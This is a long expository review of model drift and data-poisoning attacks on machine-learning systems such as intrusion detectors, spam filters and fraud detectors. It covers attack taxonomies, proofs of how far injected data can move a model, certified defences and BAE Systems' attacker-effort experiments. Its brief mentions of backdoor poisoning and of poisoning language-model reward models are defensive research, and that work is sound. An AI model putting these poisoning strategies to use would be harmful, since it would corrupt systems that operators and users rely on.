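# Model drift attacks: how injected data changes the behaviour of deployed machine-learning systems

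## What a model drift attack is and where the data enter

A model drift attack is the deliberate injection of data into a machine-learning system to make its behaviour worsen over time. The usual targets are classifiers, which learn from examples to sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail, or hostile and ordinary network traffic. Because spammers change their wording and companies install new software, operators usually update these models with recent data. Anyone who can add to that data has some influence over what the model learns. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) start their classification of attacks from the observation that the adaptability that makes learning useful for computer security is also a vulnerability.

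### One detector, from data collection to retraining

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses a network intrusion detector to argue for looking for attacks across the whole data pipeline, not just in the learning algorithm. In a hypothetical detector at a mid-sized company, sensors first record traffic, and software then turns each connection into features, which are numbers such as its duration or the bytes it carried. Anyone on the internet can send packets to the company, so outsiders can introduce data at this stage without breaking in.

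Many detectors then need labels that mark each example as hostile or benign. An analyst or an automatic tool may assign them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how attackers can submit malware files to a threat-intelligence platform. They don't choose the labels, which come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. In fraud detection, the label often depends on whether the customer disputes the payment, which may happen weeks later or never. Fraudsters who pay from their own accounts can keep a payment recorded as honest by not disputing it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk-decision systems, points out that when labels are delayed, poisoned records can enter a retraining batch before anyone detects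 them, and the evidence of the damage is then in the same labels that should serve as the check.

Some intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like from unlabelled data and flag whatever differs from it. An outsider's connections can therefore become part of what the system learns as normal just by arriving while it is collecting data.

During training, an algorithm sets the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to fit the collected examples. Data from public sources can also enter at this stage, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. After deployment, the detector computes an output for each new connection, a step called inference. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, so inputs from outsiders don't change how the detector works.

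Monitoring and retraining can let incoming data change a deployed system. Operators watch error rates and often run a drift detector, a statistical test or model that raises an alarm when incoming data or performance change. The drift detector may itself learn from incoming data, which gives attackers another entry point. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a study of drift detection in security systems, assumes an attacker who wants to evade both an online drift detector and the classifier behind it. When operators retrain the model, they fit it again, from scratch or from its current state, on data that include newly collected examples, so earlier inputs become training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that guard industrial plants, which operators retrain on data from daily operation because the plant's signals shift as it runs. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors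 while operators collect these data, and the retrained detector later lets the real attack pass.

Online learning shortens the interval by updating the model with each example or batch as it arrives. Papernot and colleagues warn that an attacker can then alter the model slowly with inputs crafted for the purpose. In test-time adaptation, the model updates itself during inference from unlabelled inputs, without an analyst reviewing them first. It may, for instance, recompute the averages it uses to scale its features from the current batch, or adjust its parameters to make its outputs on that batch more confident.

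### Natural drift, poisoning and evasion

Operators retrain because data change even when nobody attacks. Most learning methods assume that training data and later data come from the same distribution, but this assumption can fail in two ways. The inputs can change, as when the company adopts videoconferencing and long, high-volume connections that used to be rare become common. The relation between inputs and correct outputs can also change. If administrators stop using a remote-access tool and intruders start using it, a connection that was benign last year is a sign of a break-in this year, although its features are identical.

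Researchers call the first kind of change data drift and the second concept drift, though they often conflate the two. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025), which covers methods for inferring which sites users of the Tor anonymity network visit, concludes that many effects blamed on concept drift in that field were due to data drift. Retraining is typically enough when the inputs change, but if the relation changes, the model needs to keep learning, which leaves it open to outsiders' data for longer.

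Both kinds of change are natural drift if no attacker causes them. Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or adapts to. Evasion is altering an input so that the unchanged model gets it wrong, as when a fraudster makes stolen-card payments look like ordinary shopping. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* adds that a monitor that compares only the features of incoming payments with a reference may not detect this, because the payments look right and only the decisions about them are wrong.

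### Transient and persistent damage

If an attacker floods the intrusion detector with disguised connections while its parameters are frozen and it stores nothing about past traffic, the result is transient degradation. The error rate rises during the flood and returns to its old level afterwards, because the detector itself has not changed. The attack causes a persistent shift if the company retrains the detector every Sunday on the week's traffic and the attacker's connections enter the batch labelled as benign. On Monday the detector accepts connections that it would have flagged before, including connections from people who have nothing to do with the attacker, and it goes on accepting them after the attacker has left.

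Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, make the same distinction for language models. They call an attack transient if it lasts for one interaction or session, and persistent if it affects the model's later behaviour. They class attacks at inference, such as prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, as transient, and the poisoning of training data as persistent. This match between phase and persistence holds only for systems that do not learn in use, because under online learning or test-time adaptation an input at inference can change the model's later behaviour.

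An attack counts as a model drift attack if it changes something the system stores, which can include more than the model's parameters. A system may also store alarm thresholds, running averages or an index of documents that a language model consults. A fraud detector with frozen parameters can still drift if it scores each payment against the account's recent history, because the account holder's own payments make up that history.

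Testers can check whether an attack did lasting damage by stopping the injection and testing the system on clean inputs, with updating switched off so that the test doesn't alter the model. Comparing the system with a copy that ran over the same weeks without the injected data shows how much natural drift contributed. If a detector was right on 95% of clean inputs before an attack and is right on 95% again afterwards, any loss of accuracy during the attack was transient. If it scores 88% afterwards and the untouched copy scores 94%, the attack caused about six points of lasting damage.

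Later clean data can undo even persistent damage. Vassilev and colleagues report an example from federated learning, in which many clients train one model together by sending updates to a server. Attackers who control some clients can plant hidden behaviour in the shared model, but it mostly fades unless those clients keep taking part.

### What different authors call drift

"Model drift attack" has no standard definition, and related names are used both for attacks that change the model and for attacks that only evade it. BAE Systems' *Thutmose* (2016), an early study for the US Air Force, used "adversarial drift" for the slow insertion of benign data across several retrainings, which produces a persistent shift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses "adversarial concept drift" for a different attack, in which the attacker submits samples to a deployed classifier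 and uses its responses to work out which inputs will get through. The classifier's performance drops, but it has not been trained on the attacker's data, so in the terms used here this is evasion.

Other authors use different names for the persistent kind. OWASP, a software-security foundation, includes "model skewing" in its list of machine-learning risks. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) explains that attackers do this by skewing the training data through the feedback that a deployed system collects. Dark Reading's *Expert Insights* uses "online system manipulation" for nudging a still-learning system in the wrong direction through its inputs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses "model drift" most broadly, to cover natural change, hostile change and even a vendor's update to a component.

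The closest thing to an official entry is technique AML.T0031 in ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* defines it as degrading a model's performance with adversarial inputs so as to erode confidence in the system over time, where "confidence" means people's trust in the system, not the probability that a model attaches to its output. The victim then wastes time and money on repairs and on doing by hand the work that the system was meant to automate. The definition does not specify whether the model learns from the inputs, so it covers both flooding a frozen detector with disguised connections and corrupting one that retrains. The catalogue has separate entries for lasting change. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* covers persistent changes to the system, and MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, listed beneath it, includes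 training on poisoned data. Operators therefore cannot tell from an incident report that cites only AML.T0031 whether they need to repair the model or only block the sender.

### Four ways for behaviour to worsen

Accuracy falls when the model misclassifies more inputs, but a detector can miss every attack and still have high overall accuracy. If one connection in a thousand is hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time, so missed attacks and false alarms need separate counts.

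Many classifiers attach a probability, called confidence, to each output. A well-calibrated model is right in about 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence. Injected data could raise the model's confidence in those cases to 99% without changing any classification. Its accuracy would stay the same, but a bank that automatically blocks payments flagged with more than 95% confidence, and sends less certain cases to a human, would now block payments that a human would previously have reviewed.

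An explanation is usually a ranking of the features that contributed most to a decision. It gets worse when the ranking no longer reflects what drives the model. This can happen even if the decisions stay the same, because two models can reach the same decisions in different ways. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes both transient and persistent attacks on explanations. In a transient attack, the attacker perturbs an input so that its explanation changes but the prediction does not. In a persistent attack, the attacker trains the model further until its explanations mislead, without reducing its predictive performance.

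Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep the correct output when someone alters an input slightly to cause an error. A classifier in effect draws a boundary between hostile and benign examples. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that no attacker has altered, depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls on, while robustness also depends on how far away the boundary is. Injected data can move the boundary close to a cluster of hostile connections without moving it past any of them. The detector still catches them all, but an attacker can now evade it by altering a connection much less than before.

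Adversarial training adds deliberately altered examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. This makes models harder to fool but, according to Vassilev and colleagues, usually lowers their accuracy on clean data. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026) reports a similar effect in a stream of data from connected devices, where adversarially trained versions of two online models had lower and less steady accuracy than the ordinary versions.

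### The Barreno and NIST classifications

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three dimensions. Influence separates causative attacks, which act on the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the model's existing mistakes. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which let hostile inputs through, from availability attacks, which typically cause the system to block legitimate ones. Specificity runs from targeted attacks on a single input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. The combinations give eight classes of attack. A drift attack that causes a lasting shift is causative in this scheme, at least if "training data" includes everything the system adapts to, and it can fall anywhere on the other two dimensions.

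In one of their two spam examples, the attacker first sends harmless messages that contain the words of a planned advertising campaign in a different order. A filter that looks only at single words learns to treat those words as innocent and then lets the campaign through. The attacker's main difficulty is timing, because the filter has to retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign begins. In the other example, the attacker sends messages that mix spam with the vocabulary of ordinary mail, so that the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and blocks legitimate messages.

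NIST's 2025 report divides poisoning into four classes:

| Class | What the attacker does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Inserts or alters training data | Performance falls on inputs in general |
| Targeted poisoning | Inserts or alters training data, usually without control of the labels | Predictions change on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Adds a trigger pattern to training examples and later to inputs | The model misclassifies inputs that carry the trigger |
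| Model poisoning | Changes the model's parameters directly or sends malicious updates in federated learning | Performance falls in general, or only on chosen inputs |

"Availability" means different things in the two schemes. Barreno and colleagues use it mainly for false alarms, while NIST uses it for general degradation, which is closer to what Barreno and colleagues call indiscriminate. Availability poisoning in NIST's sense is the class closest to what most people picture as a drift attack. It is also the easiest to notice, because ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Targeted and backdoor poisoning also have lasting effects, but they are harder to catch because a clean test set will miss them unless it contains the chosen inputs or the trigger. Editing a model's parameters directly is not a drift attack in the sense used here, because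 the attacker injects no data.

### What an attacker may know and control

Results about drift attacks depend heavily on what researchers assume about the attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs, and gray-box attacks lie between. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training set, because it is safer to overestimate an attacker. The attacker in *Learn to Adapt* is weaker in some respects. It knows the features and the distribution of the data, can query the model, and can manipulate training data over repeated rounds, but it does not know the classifier's design, its defences or when it retrains. Not knowing the retraining schedule makes attacks that depend on timing harder to carry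 out.

An attacker may have only partial control over the data. They may be able to add examples but not remove any, or choose the examples but not their labels. Barreno and colleagues note that routers between the attacker and the sensor can also alter packets or change their order, so the examples may not arrive as the attacker sent them.

Experiments most often vary the injection fraction, the share of the learning or adaptation data that the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues doubt that a learner could learn much of use if an attacker had arbitrary control over all of its data, and they concentrate on partial control. Attacker effort is a different measure, the number of injected examples needed to produce a stated change in behaviour. A thousand injected connections make up 10% of the data for a detector that retrains only on the latest week's 10,000 connections, but 0.1% for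 one that retrains on an archive of a million.

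## What theory proves about how far injected data can move a model

The link between attacker effort and damage is easiest to calculate for a centroid anomaly detector, a simple model that many intrusion detection systems have used. It stores the mean of past data, called the centroid, accepts new points within a fixed distance r of it as normal, and flags the rest. When the detector learns online, every point it accepts also enters the mean, so the region it accepts moves with the data.

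To make the detector accept a hostile point currently outside this region, an attacker can send harmless points that the detector accepts and that pull the mean towards the hostile one. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse an attacker who can add points but not change or delete stored ones, and who knows the algorithm and the current mean throughout. They consider this knowledge realistic because anyone who can listen to the traffic on its way to the detector can compute roughly the same mean. They measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, the distance the mean has moved towards the hostile point, in units of the radius r. A hostile point 1.5 radii from the original mean becomes acceptable when D reaches 0.5.

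### A detector that keeps all its data

The attacker's best move is a point exactly r from the current mean, on the straight line towards the hostile point. A nearer point would pull less, and the detector would reject a farther one. If the detector starts with n points, it averages over n + 1 after the attacker's first addition, so the mean moves by 1/(n + 1) radii. The next addition moves it by 1/(n + 2) radii, and so on. After i additions the displacement is

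D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to reach a displacement of D. Nelson and Joseph had already found this kind of exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give a different proof.

The number of points an attacker must inject grows much faster than the distance the mean moves, as a worked example shows (the arithmetic is not in their paper). Suppose r = 1 and the detector starts with 1,000 points and keeps them all. Moving the mean by 0.5 takes about 1,000(e^0.5 − 1) = 649 injected points. Moving it by 5, ten times as far, takes about 147,000, or 227 times as many. Even these figures assume that no ordinary traffic arrives during the attack to pull the mean back.

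Few deployed detectors have this protection, because a detector that never discards old data adapts more and more slowly to natural drift. A company that retrains its detector on only the latest week's traffic, for example, loses the protection.

### A detector with finite memory

If the detector instead always averages over n points, discarding one whenever it accepts another, the attacker's influence no longer weakens with time. Each added point moves the mean by 1/n radii, so the displacement after i additions is i/n. With 1,000 stored points, a displacement of 0.5 takes 500 additions. A displacement of 5 takes 5,000, about a thirtieth as many as when the detector discards nothing.

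Kloft and Laskov prove this for a detector that discards a copy of the current mean, which gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/n. The same result holds on average if it discards a random stored point, and they argue that discarding the oldest point is no safer.

Another kind of detector discards the stored point nearest to the new one. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, the displacement still grew linearly, even though an attacker who sends many similar points might be expected to mostly replace their own. The displacement grew faster when the data had more dimensions. In high-dimensional data even the nearest stored point tends to be far away, so replacing it moves the mean a long way. Storing more points slows all of these attacks in proportion, but it also slows adaptation to natural drift.

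### An attacker who controls only part of the traffic

Outsiders usually have to share the detector's attention with ordinary users. Let v be the attacker's share of arriving points, and let the detector give each new point a weight of 1/n. An attacker's point moves the mean forward by 1/n radii. An ordinary point lies, on average, at the original mean, so it pulls the current mean back by D/n. The expected change with each arrival is therefore

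[v − (1 − v)D]/n.

Legitimate traffic pulls the mean back more strongly the further it moves. This pull balances the attacker's push when the displacement D, measured in radii, equals v/(1 − v), where v is the attacker's share of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement approaches this value and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the mean by at most 0.053 radii, and one who needs to move it by 0.5 radii must supply a third of the traffic.

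The table applies the three results to a detector with 1,000 stored points. In the two middle columns, the attacker sends all the new data.

| Displacement wanted | Points needed, nothing discarded | Points needed, finite memory | Share of traffic needed, finite memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 | 33% |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

An attacker who sends a small share of the data soon gains little by continuing. With v = 5% and n = 1,000, the same formula gives an expected displacement of 95% of the ceiling after about 3,150 arrivals, only about 158 of them from the attacker. Individual runs can somewhat exceed the ceiling by chance, particularly if the memory is small, but Kloft and Laskov show that this variation vanishes as the memory and the number of arrivals grow.

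A simulation tested this result on a detector with a memory of 100,000 points and an attacker who controlled 5% of the traffic. It compared the detector's displacement with the theoretical curve over ten runs of 500,000 arrivals each. In a test on recorded web traffic, the theory predicted that the attacker would need to control 15.2% of the traffic for one exploit to succeed. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

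The proof of this ceiling assumes that ordinary points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution centred on the original mean. Natural drift breaks this assumption. If ordinary traffic moves towards the hostile point, it causes part of the displacement the attacker wants, without any injected data.

The simple version of the proof also assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary point, even after the mean has moved. In reality, ordinary points on the far side would start to fall outside the accepted region. The detector would flag them and stop learning from them, which would weaken their pull on the mean. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores a safe copy of the detector and suspends learning if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The ceiling then becomes [v + α(1 − v)]/[(1 − v)(1 − α)], which is 0.058 instead of 0.053 for a 5% share and a limit of 0.5%.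 The safeguard requires the operator to measure false alarms before the detector learns from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back for a day or so to get a reliable estimate, but that is too short for a fraud team whose labels arrive weeks later.

The attacker's share of the data can be much larger than the size of the whole system suggests. A small website may receive little ordinary traffic at night, so an attacker could supply much of what arrives then. If a fraud detector scores payments by the account's own history, a fraudster who owns the account supplies all the data (v = 1), and there is no limit on how far the model can move. The limit also doesn't apply to a system that averages in whatever it receives without first rejecting distant points, because a single extreme value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes.

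### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Most classifiers have no centre whose movement can be calculated by hand. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by whether a weighted sum of the features is positive or negative. The learner adjusts the weights by online gradient descent. After each example, it shrinks the weights slightly and moves them a small step in the direction that reduces its error on that example. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

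The attacker starts with a stream of T labelled examples and may alter at most K of them. The learner forces every example into a fixed range, which rules out extreme values. If w_T stands for the weights after the last example and f for the damage that the attacker wants, such as the error rate, the problem is to

maximise f(w_T), changing at most K examples, each within the allowed range, where w_T is the result of online gradient descent on the altered stream.

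This version, which Wang and Chaudhuri call semi-online, applies to a model that is used only after training. In their fully-online version, the model is also used during training, so the attacker instead maximises the sum f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T). In both versions, the attacker knows the entire data stream in advance.

An altered example affects every later set of weights, so its position matters as much as its content. There are about 3 × 10^33 ways to choose 20 examples from a stream of 400, too many to try. Wang and Chaudhuri work backwards through the stream to calculate how a small change to each example would affect the final result, then alter examples in the most damaging direction. They tried three ways of choosing positions: the examples with the largest calculated effect, one unbroken run of examples, and a block at the start followed by more altered examples at regular intervals.

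The experiments used streams of 400 examples drawn from synthetic data, two image datasets and a set of spam emails. Except on the synthetic data, the optimised attacks were highly effective, and the best of them did more damage than label flipping or an attack that ignored the order of the stream. Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, and the attacks on them concentrated on the early examples, which had the most influence. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly and only the final classifier counted, the attacks moved to the end of the stream. The researchers suggest averaging many recent classifiers so that no small group of examples has too much influence, but they did not test this.

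Unlike the centroid bounds, these results show that a certain amount of damage is possible but not that more is impossible, because the search does not always find the worst attack. Real attackers will rarely know a whole stream in advance, and many, like spammers, can add examples but cannot alter other people's.

### An attacker who cannot see the future

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that the attacker knows future data. The attacker knows the learner's update rule and starting model and sees each example as it arrives, but does not know the later examples or the distribution they come from. At each step, the attacker may replace the current example with an altered one. They incur one penalty for the size of the alteration and another for every step at which the model is not yet as they want it. The attacker tries to keep the total penalty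 low, with future penalties counting for less.

This is a problem in control theory, which studies how to steer a system whose future is uncertain. The attacker uses the examples seen so far to estimate what will come, plans several alterations ahead, makes only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives. Zhang and colleagues also developed an attack that does not require the attacker to know the update rule. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error. Both attacks were nearly optimal in their experiments.

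Another proof bounds how much the attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution. The attacker's total cost exceeds that of an attacker who knows the distribution by at most γCε/(1 − γ)², where ε measures the difference between the estimated and true distributions, C is the largest possible cost of a single step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the next step's cost relative to the current one. If the examples come from a finite set, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the attacker observes n of them, so keeping the distribution secret protects a defender only temporarily.

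However, the guarantee is weak for an attacker who plans far ahead. No attack can have a total cost above C/(1 − γ). With 1,000 possible examples and γ = 0.99, the formula implies that the attacker would have to observe about 14 million examples before the proven limit fell below that maximum, at 95% confidence. With γ = 0.9, about 113,000 would be enough. The experiments provide better evidence than the theorem does that attackers can do well with less data.

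The theory assumes that the data distribution never changes. If it drifted naturally, the attacker's old observations would be at least partly misleading. The theory also assumes that the learner updates after every example and that the attacker can intercept each one before it reaches the learner. A company that collects data from many sources and retrains once a week meets neither condition.

### Certificates against attackers who adapt

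Defenders want a certificate, which is a proven limit on how far any attack can move a model. Earlier certificates mostly covered attackers who poison a fixed dataset before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates against attackers who watch the model as it learns and choose each poisoned example accordingly. The attacker may know the model's full history, but can poison each arriving example only with a fixed probability p and must choose poisoned examples from an allowed set.

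The method assigns a number λ to every possible state of the model. For each state and each allowed poisoned example, the defender adds the current loss to the expected change in λ over the next update. Let B be the largest value this sum can take. Over many updates, the changes in λ add up to its last value minus its first, and if λ is bounded, the effect of this difference on the average shrinks to zero. The long-run average loss therefore cannot exceed B. This holds for any attacker strategy because B covers every state and every allowed example. The defender can choose λ to make B low.

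A simple example, not taken from the paper, illustrates the method. A learner estimates a mean whose true value is 0. After each new point, it moves its estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards that point. Poisoned points can be at most R. The loss is θ, the error in the attacker's direction, and λ is set to θ/η. Each update changes θ by at most η(pR − θ) on average, so λ rises by at most pR − θ on average. Adding the loss θ to this bound gives pR for every value of θ. The average error therefore cannot exceed pR, which is 0.05 if p = 5% and R = 1.

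This is close to the centroid detector's 0.053, but the gap grows for stronger attackers. At p = 50%, the limit is 0.5 here and 1 for the centroid. The centroid's limit is higher because its region of acceptance moves with the mean, which lets the attacker send ever more distant points, while the allowed set in this example is fixed.

In practical cases, Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions so that standard software can search for a good one. They do this for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers that shrink their weights a little at each update. The shrinking limits the damage an attacker can do. If σ is its strength and every example has length at most 1, the weights can never grow longer than 1/σ, even if the attacker supplies all the data. Stronger shrinking tightens this limit but can make the classifier worse on clean data. They therefore choose σ and the learning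 rate by weighing performance on clean data against the certificate on related tasks, such as telling a handwritten 4 from a 9. They then use those values on another task, such as telling a 1 from a 7.

Researchers calculated certificates, which are upper limits on the loss an attack can cause, for three image datasets with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They then attacked the classifiers in three ways, and the measured losses always stayed below these limits. The damage from the worst possible attack must therefore lie between that of the strongest attack they tried and the certified limit. They also applied the method to a simple reward model, which scores a language model's answers for qualities such as helpfulness, because developers often train reward models on ratings from users they cannot vet.

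The certificates give an upper bound on hinge loss, which is never lower than the error rate. A certified loss of 0.3 therefore guarantees at most 30% errors, but the bound tells us nothing about the error rate when it is above 1.

Of the assumptions behind these results, the fixed probability p is the easiest for real attackers to break. Someone who supplies 5% of a year's data might send it all in two or three weeks and dominate what the model learns during that time. The certificates limit the long-run average, so they allow short periods of severe failure. They also apply only while the data distribution stays the same as the one for which the defender calculated them. Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks, which include nearly all modern language and image models, to future work.

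### Theorems about continual learning

In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and usually can't return to earlier ones. Many methods use regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from the previous parameters, to keep the model from forgetting what it has learned. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies when such a model still converges, meaning that its excess error shrinks to zero as the tasks accumulate.

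Hu and Duan sort attacks by their frequency, their budget and how they change the data. An attack is frequent if the attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks, and infrequent if the attacker poisons a fixed number however many tasks follow. The budget is the average squared size of the changes to a poisoned task. Hu and Duan call it unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to the total number of tasks, and bounded if it grows more slowly. The attacker may shift the mean of the data in a chosen direction or only raise its variance by adding noise that averages to zero.

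| Tasks poisoned | Budget per task | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Bounded | Shifted mean | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed share | Unbounded | Shifted mean or raised variance | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Shifted mean or raised variance | Convergence, if the learner checks for poisoned tasks |
| Fixed share | Bounded | Raised variance only | Convergence, faster with a suitable penalty |

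The proof of the negative results uses a learner that estimates a single number w*. Each task provides one noisy reading of w*, and the learner's new estimate is a weighted average of its old estimate and the reading. If the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every reading, the readings look like honest readings of w* + Δ, and the estimate settles there. The learner can resist only by giving new readings so little weight that it never fully corrects its starting error, and so never converges to w*. If the attacker shifts one reading in ten by Δ and the learner weights all readings equally, the estimate ends up wrong by 0.1Δ. More data does not reduce this error, because the share of poisoned readings stays the same.

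Noise is easier to overcome than a shift in the mean. To remove its starting error, the learner must give its T readings weights that add up to 1. Noise with variance M then adds at least M/T to the expected squared error, and equal weights achieve this minimum. This added error shrinks as T grows if M is constant, but not if M grows in proportion to T. An attacker who can only add noise therefore needs an ever larger budget to do lasting damage, while a modest budget is enough for one who can shift the mean.

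The theorem proves that, for some problems, no regularisation-type method can guarantee convergence. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that no defence succeeds in these cases. The theorem does not rule out defences that use outside information, such as a small set of examples that the operator has checked by hand.

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a check that compares the model's two latest updates, cancelling the influence of everything before them. If the result exceeds a threshold, the learner discards both updates and returns to the earlier model. Some poisoned tasks can stay below the threshold, which in the general version of the theorem grows with √T, where T is the total number of tasks. But each task has a weight of only about 1/T in the final model, so K undetected tasks move it by about K/√T and add about K²/T to the squared error. For a fixed K, this added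 error shrinks to zero as T grows, but if K is ten times larger, T must be a hundred times larger to keep the error the same.

When attacks are frequent but only add bounded noise, discarding every suspicious task would remove most of the data. Hu and Duan instead choose the penalty that minimises the error under the worst noise the attacker could add. With an ordinary penalty, the attacker can concentrate on whichever direction in the data is least well determined, and the damage in that direction can account for most of the total. The new penalty spreads the damage over several vulnerable directions. They prove that this speeds up convergence only for the special case in which the set of vulnerable directions stays the same over time.

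In tests on two image datasets, each split into 100 tasks of which ten were poisoned, the check flagged every poisoned task, even when the model was a neural network that the proofs don't cover. On one dataset, the attack was hardly visible in test accuracy. The tests replaced the theorem's threshold with a simpler one, a multiple of the recent average.

The convergence proofs assume linear regression with the same true parameters in every task. This assumption fails for a spam filter whenever the relation between wording and spam changes, and for a language model that learns a new subject with each task. The attacker in the proofs changes only labels, but people who submit files to a malware platform choose the files while others label them. There is also little reason to expect infrequent attacks on systems that retrain on data from the public, since an attacker who can contribute to one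 week's batch can usually contribute to the next. If such an attacker can shift the mean, the first row of the table applies, and no guarantee is possible even when the attacker's budget is bounded.

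## Experiments on models that are retrained or learn continuously

The proofs about displacement cover models simple enough to analyse mathematically. For most other models, researchers have to run an attack and measure how much injected data it needs. BAE Systems tried to make these measurements comparable in Thutmose, a project for the US Air Force Research Laboratory that ran from September 2013 to November 2015. The team tested anomaly detectors against an attacker who wants one particular anomaly to pass as normal.

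### The Thutmose effort measure

Suppose a detector gives each point a score and accepts it as normal if the score is above a threshold γ. Let x₀ be the anomaly that the attacker wants to get through and I the list of points injected so far. Let g_I(x) be the score of a point x after the detector has trained on its original data plus I. The test repeats these steps:

1. Among all points with g_I(x) > γ, which the current detector would accept, find the one whose addition would raise the score of x₀ the most.
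2. Add this point to I and retrain the detector.
3. Stop if g_I(x₀) is now above γ. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The attacker's effort is the final number of points in I. Step 1 considers only accepted points because BAE Systems assumed that flagged data would not enter the training set.

The attacker in these tests knew the algorithm, the training data and every score, and the detector retrained after each injected point. In the basic procedure, only the attacker added data. BAE Systems chose these conditions as a worst case and planned to remove the assumptions one by one, but most of them remained. A real attacker would usually need more points, because ordinary traffic counteracts the injected data.

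The count may be higher than the true minimum, because choosing the best point in each round does not always give the shortest sequence, and for complicated models the search may miss the best point. A count of 50 therefore shows that 50 points are enough under the test's assumptions, but 40 might also be enough.

### The colour experiment

The team first used colours, which are easy to picture, as data points. Each colour was given by three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Normal colours came from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 30, so most were muted. The attacker wanted the detector to accept either green-yellow (173, 255, 47) or goldenrod (255, 193, 37).

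The earliest tests, from 2014, used a hidden Markov model, which gives a sequence a probability based on how often it has seen each value and on transitions between a few hidden states. Here the three colour values formed the sequence. The effect of a single injected point on the target's probability was almost exactly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training points. The number of points needed therefore rose linearly with the size of the training set, while the share stayed about the same:

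| Target | Attacker may add any point | Detector must accept each point |
|---|---|---|
| Green-yellow | 0.37% of the training set | 0.62% |
| Goldenrod | 0.73% | 1.10% |

With 100,000 training points, an attacker would need to inject about 615 points to get green-yellow accepted under the stricter rule. A larger training set therefore hinders an attacker who can create only a fixed number of examples, but not one who supplies a fixed share of the data the operator collects.

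Goldenrod started out much less probable than green-yellow, so its average probability had to rise about 5,100-fold to reach the threshold, compared with about 560-fold for green-yellow. It still took only about twice as many points. The model multiplies probabilities, so making a few rare values more common can raise the result steeply.

Accepting only points that look normal raised the attacker's effort by a factor of 1.7 for green-yellow and 1.5 for goldenrod. BAE Systems says in its summary of the trends that the effort "at least doubles", but its own figures do not support this. The comparison is also uneven because the team left out training sets on which an attacker limited to normal-looking points could not start. If a value such as 255 never occurred in the training data, the model gave any colour that contained it a probability of zero, so the attacker could not introduce the value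 without being flagged. The median starting probability of both colours was zero until the training set had about 24,000 points, so below that size the limited attacker could not start on at least half of the training sets.

Later tests compared the hidden Markov model with the centroid detector, a one-class support vector machine and a k-means detector. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data using a subset of the training points, called support vectors. The k-means detector divides the data into clusters and accepts any point close enough to a cluster's centre.

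The attack succeeded much sooner against the support vector machine than against the centroid detector. The support vector machine's score for a point depends mainly on how close the nearest support vectors are, so the attacker could insert an accepted point as near as possible to the target, then another slightly nearer. The centroid detector uses a single mean, which moves only a little with each added point. Colours that looked more anomalous at the start clearly took more effort with the centroid detector and the hidden Markov model, but this relation was looser for the support vector machine.

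BAE Systems also compared several ways of searching for the most damaging point, including a quick rule and general-purpose search methods. The table shows how many points each method needed to get green-yellow accepted by a detector with 1,000 training points.

| Detector | Quick rule | Genetic algorithm | Nelder–Mead | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
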